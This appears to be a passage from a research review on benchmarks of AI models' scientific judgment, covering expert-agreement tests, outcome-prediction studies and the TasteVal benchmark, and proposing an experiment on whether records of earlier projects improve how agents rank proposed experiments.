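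The human baseline was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26 percent of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18 percent in their ideas. They found the same problems as the papers much more often than the same approaches. Larger sets of proposals didn't close the gap, even when they contained as many proposals as there were papers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since researchers who wrote a paper in August 2026 could read everything published earlier that year. A bigger weakness is that matching human ideas doesn't seem to measure quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest, at 22.5 out of 100 compared with an average of 38.5 for all the models.

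The expert ratings are therefore more informative. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. On expected success, the proposals averaged 50.4 and the papers 70.7. Proposals that no paper had matched scored lowest, at 46.6, so they don't look like good ideas that people had overlooked. However, published ideas have usually already held up in an experiment, and the reviewers correctly identified 86 percent of the proposals as coming from AI, which could have influenced their ratings.

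*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar measure for single decisions. It scores a model's suggested next step by how closely it resembles the step that human researchers took, so a model that suggested a better step would lose points.

### Agreeing with experts

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, models chose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them. AI safety needs such a test because answers to many of its questions, such as how to reduce the risks of future systems, can't be scored reliably.

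The experts initially agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for ratings they gave with strong confidence after discussing their differences one-on-one. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a clear gap in ratings, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77 percent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60 percent of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this result is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

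Limiting the test to clear cases makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the close decisions, where good judgment might matter most. The experts could also agree and be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals. There may also be no single expert opinion to match. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers in quantum algorithms had opposite preferences on the same pairs of research directions, for instance because one valued novelty and another valued broad usefulness.

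### Predicting results before running experiments

Experimental results are a better test of predictions than expert opinion, because a prediction can be right even if every expert disagrees with it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at choosing which of two research ideas would work better. A system built for the task was 63.6 percent accurate on a set of 35 ideas tested by researchers recruited for the study.

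By October 2026, ordinary models clearly beat chance on a related task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing programs in eight machine learning competitions. Given the current program, its score and the proposed change, a model predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82 percent of the ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes. If the predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, choosing the idea with the highest prediction would capture √0.49 = 70 percent of the gain from choosing the best idea.

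This overstates how well the model would choose in practice, because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to be changes that would lower the score. Telling a good idea from a bad one is easier than ranking 16 ideas that are all meant to help. As a check, the researchers also had two different models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 had nearly the same effect with both. A test of judgment can therefore score the choice of idea separately from the coding, if it describes the ideas precisely enough.

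*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested agents on experiments they had proposed themselves. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper. The models predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and three language models judged the experiments' value.

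An agent's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. This is not clear evidence of judgment, because taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, and the agents mostly ranked their experiments in the order they wrote them.

The agents' predictions were better than assuming the same success rate for every experiment, with an average squared error of 0.192 instead of 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model did just as well after reading only the paper and the list of experiments, so the agents' own literature searches had not measurably improved their predictions. A memory system that gives an agent more information about a problem may therefore not improve its choices.

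### Separating the researcher from the coder

The TasteVal benchmark of Jaffe and Sherburn measures judgment over a whole project. The model being tested acts as the researcher, describing experiments and interpreting the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts had the same coder and the same budget of 40 hours on one H100 processor. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning a model, and the final score comes from data the researcher never sees.

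The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score. Better coding can't explain the difference, because the models and the humans all used the same coder.

Needing fewer experiments could still reflect another kind of know-how, since a researcher who remembers a good recipe from the literature will need fewer even with ordinary judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that they used known recipes, combined known parts or modified them, and that none contained a newly invented part. The models were also worse than the best human experts at judging whether a result was real, which is an important part of research judgment. In the strongest human attempts, researchers measured early on how much scores varied by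 chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

The tasks come with a clear goal and a quick score, so the benchmark doesn't test how well a model chooses a problem or decides what to measure. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

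### Studies that combine experience and judgment

These tests measure the judgment a model gets from training, including any further training on other people's choices. The memory studies instead look at what agents gain from experience on earlier problems. Qin and colleagues, for example, gave agents such experience and found that most of the benefit was a faster start, but they didn't test the agents' choices of experiments separately.

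Two studies come close to combining search memory with research judgment. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses lessons from past experiments to decide whether a new one deserves a full run. If the lessons aren't enough, it runs a small pilot first. The agent scored 0.674 on 25 research topics, against 0.596 for the best competing system. But its store of lessons starts empty on every topic, and Wei and colleagues leave transfer between topics to future work. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selects which candidates an agent runs, using solutions the agent has already tried. This raised an agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilots.

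The study that goes furthest is *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether records of experiments in some settings help a model predict the results of experiments in another. The main transfer test used five setups for training small language models from scratch. For each setup, Opus 5 predicted the effects of 71 changes that the researchers had already tested there, without seeing the results. It made these predictions once with no records and once with 244 records from the other four setups. The records excluded the 71 changes and anything nearly identical to them.

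The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. The "similar changes" column shows results for a simple statistical method that predicts each effect from the most similar changes in the records.

| Setup | Opus 5, no records | Similar changes in other setups | Opus 5, records from other setups |
|---|---|---|---|
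| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.71 |

The records improved the ranking in all five setups. The simple method of looking up what had worked before did worse than the model with no records, so the model with records had to do more than that. In one case, the simple method predicted that a variant of an optimiser called Muon would help Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse.

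Better rankings also led to better choices. When the model picked three experiments out of 16, the gain it lost by missing the best one fell by 52 percent on average, although the choices didn't improve for Marin. In a longer search on OLMo3-100M with 24 experiments, records from other setups raised the best final gain by 11.6 percent, almost three-quarters of the 15.8 percent increase from records of the same setup.

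This is good evidence that records from earlier experiments can improve judgment in a new setting. It is unclear how far this extends, because all five setups train language models with 100 to 190 million parameters. Knowing which optimisers help such models wouldn't help with an unrelated problem such as circle packing. The researchers also supplied the records, so the study doesn't test whether an agent can draw useful lessons from its own varied projects.

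### The missing experiment

The missing test would have an agent that has finished many different projects, perhaps 50, including packings, kernels and model training, rank proposed experiments on a new kind of problem before anyone runs them. Its rankings would be compared with those of the same model without that history.

1. Choose new problems that differ from the earlier projects and are recent enough that the model can't remember the results.
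2. Have a third model propose 16 experiments for each problem, all meant to improve the result. Every version of the agent ranks the same 16, so none benefits from proposing better ones.
3. Shuffle the list before each ranking, since Kanke's agents favoured whatever came first.
4. Record the ranking and the predicted size of each effect.
5. Have a separate coding agent run all 16 experiments, with several random seeds, without seeing the rankings.
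6. Score each ranking by its correlation with the actual results, and by how much gain the top three choices missed.

Different versions of the history would show what kind of experience matters.

| What the model gets from earlier projects | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| Records of all experiments, with their results | Whether experience improves the ranking |
| The same records, with the results shuffled between experiments | Whether reading about many experiments is enough |
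| Only notes on tools, crashes and file formats | Whether know-how explains the gain |

If the version with complete records ranks experiments better than the other three, it has learned judgment from its earlier projects. Faster coding can't produce this result, because the agent writes no code. If the agent stores its experience in its weights, the baseline is the model before it was trained on that experience.

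The number of new problems depends on how much the benefit varies between them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gain of 0.10 in rank correlation, at the usual 5 percent significance level, one needs about

n = (2.8 × s / 0.10)²

problems, where s is the standard deviation of the gain between problems. Across the five setups in the table above, s is only about 0.04, so a handful of such similar problems would be enough. With more varied problems, s might be 0.2, and the test would need about 32.

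That would mean 512 experiments, which is affordable if they are small. In Kanke's study, a single agent's five experiments cost about $15, including the cost of proposing them. At that price, running all 512 once would cost about $1,600. Building up the history would cost more, but someone who already runs a discovery system could use its old logs.

Some of the new problems should contradict a lesson from the earlier projects, as the 11-point problem does, where a hexagonal arrangement scores zero. An agent with good judgment would notice that the lesson doesn't apply. A second round should also use the agent's ranking to choose which experiments to run. The agents in Kanke's study knew that every experiment would run, so they had less reason to rank carefully.

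### Whether better models make carried experience unnecessary

Judgment may improve mainly because companies release better models, in which case a builder could wait for those instead of building a store of experience. The best evidence comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who found that GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the human experts and Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, even though every run began without memory of earlier tasks. If this continues, a store of lessons that made an agent 1.4 times as efficient would put a builder only about six weeks ahead.

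Progress is much slower on other measures. The models' final scores in the same benchmark, relative to the experts' scores, doubled every 14.6 months. When models predicted the results of individual experiments, their error had fallen about halfway from that of a naive guess to the level of unavoidable noise. On the current trend, they would not close 90 percent of that gap until October 2030. In Baig and colleagues' test, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although they are among the strongest models at other work. In *IdeaTaste*, newer models matched fewer human ideas than older ones, but most of the models were small or inexpensive, so this is weak evidence about the best ones.

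Experience can also matter more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models on one of their setups. Rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with records from the same setup, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. This supports keeping records within a setting, but it doesn't show that records from distant problems would have a similar effect.

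Better models explain most of the improvement in judgment measured so far, partly because few people have measured the effect of carried experience. A builder can use both, because written records can move to a new model, as the insights in *Memory Transfer Learning* did. The table of versions above would show whether the new model still benefits from them. Some lessons will become unnecessary, which would fit Qin and colleagues' finding that the strongest agents gained least from experience.

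### Whether cheap search makes judgment unnecessary

If an evaluator can score an idea in seconds, a system can try thousands of ideas and needn't predict which will work. Some results outside mathematics also support this. Anthropic had AI agents search for ways to make a language model less deceptive, using safety benchmarks to score their attempts. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

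An earlier project shows how this can fail. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude searched for ways to bring out a stronger model's full potential. They recovered 97 percent of it in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven days. But those experiments used small models, and when Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant.

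When attempts can be tested quickly, judgment matters less for choosing the next one. It may hardly be worth learning for circle packing, but it remains valuable where each experiment takes days. Even with fast search, someone has to decide whether a quick test on a small model is a good guide to the result that matters. In most discovery systems, people still make that decision when they set up the evaluator.
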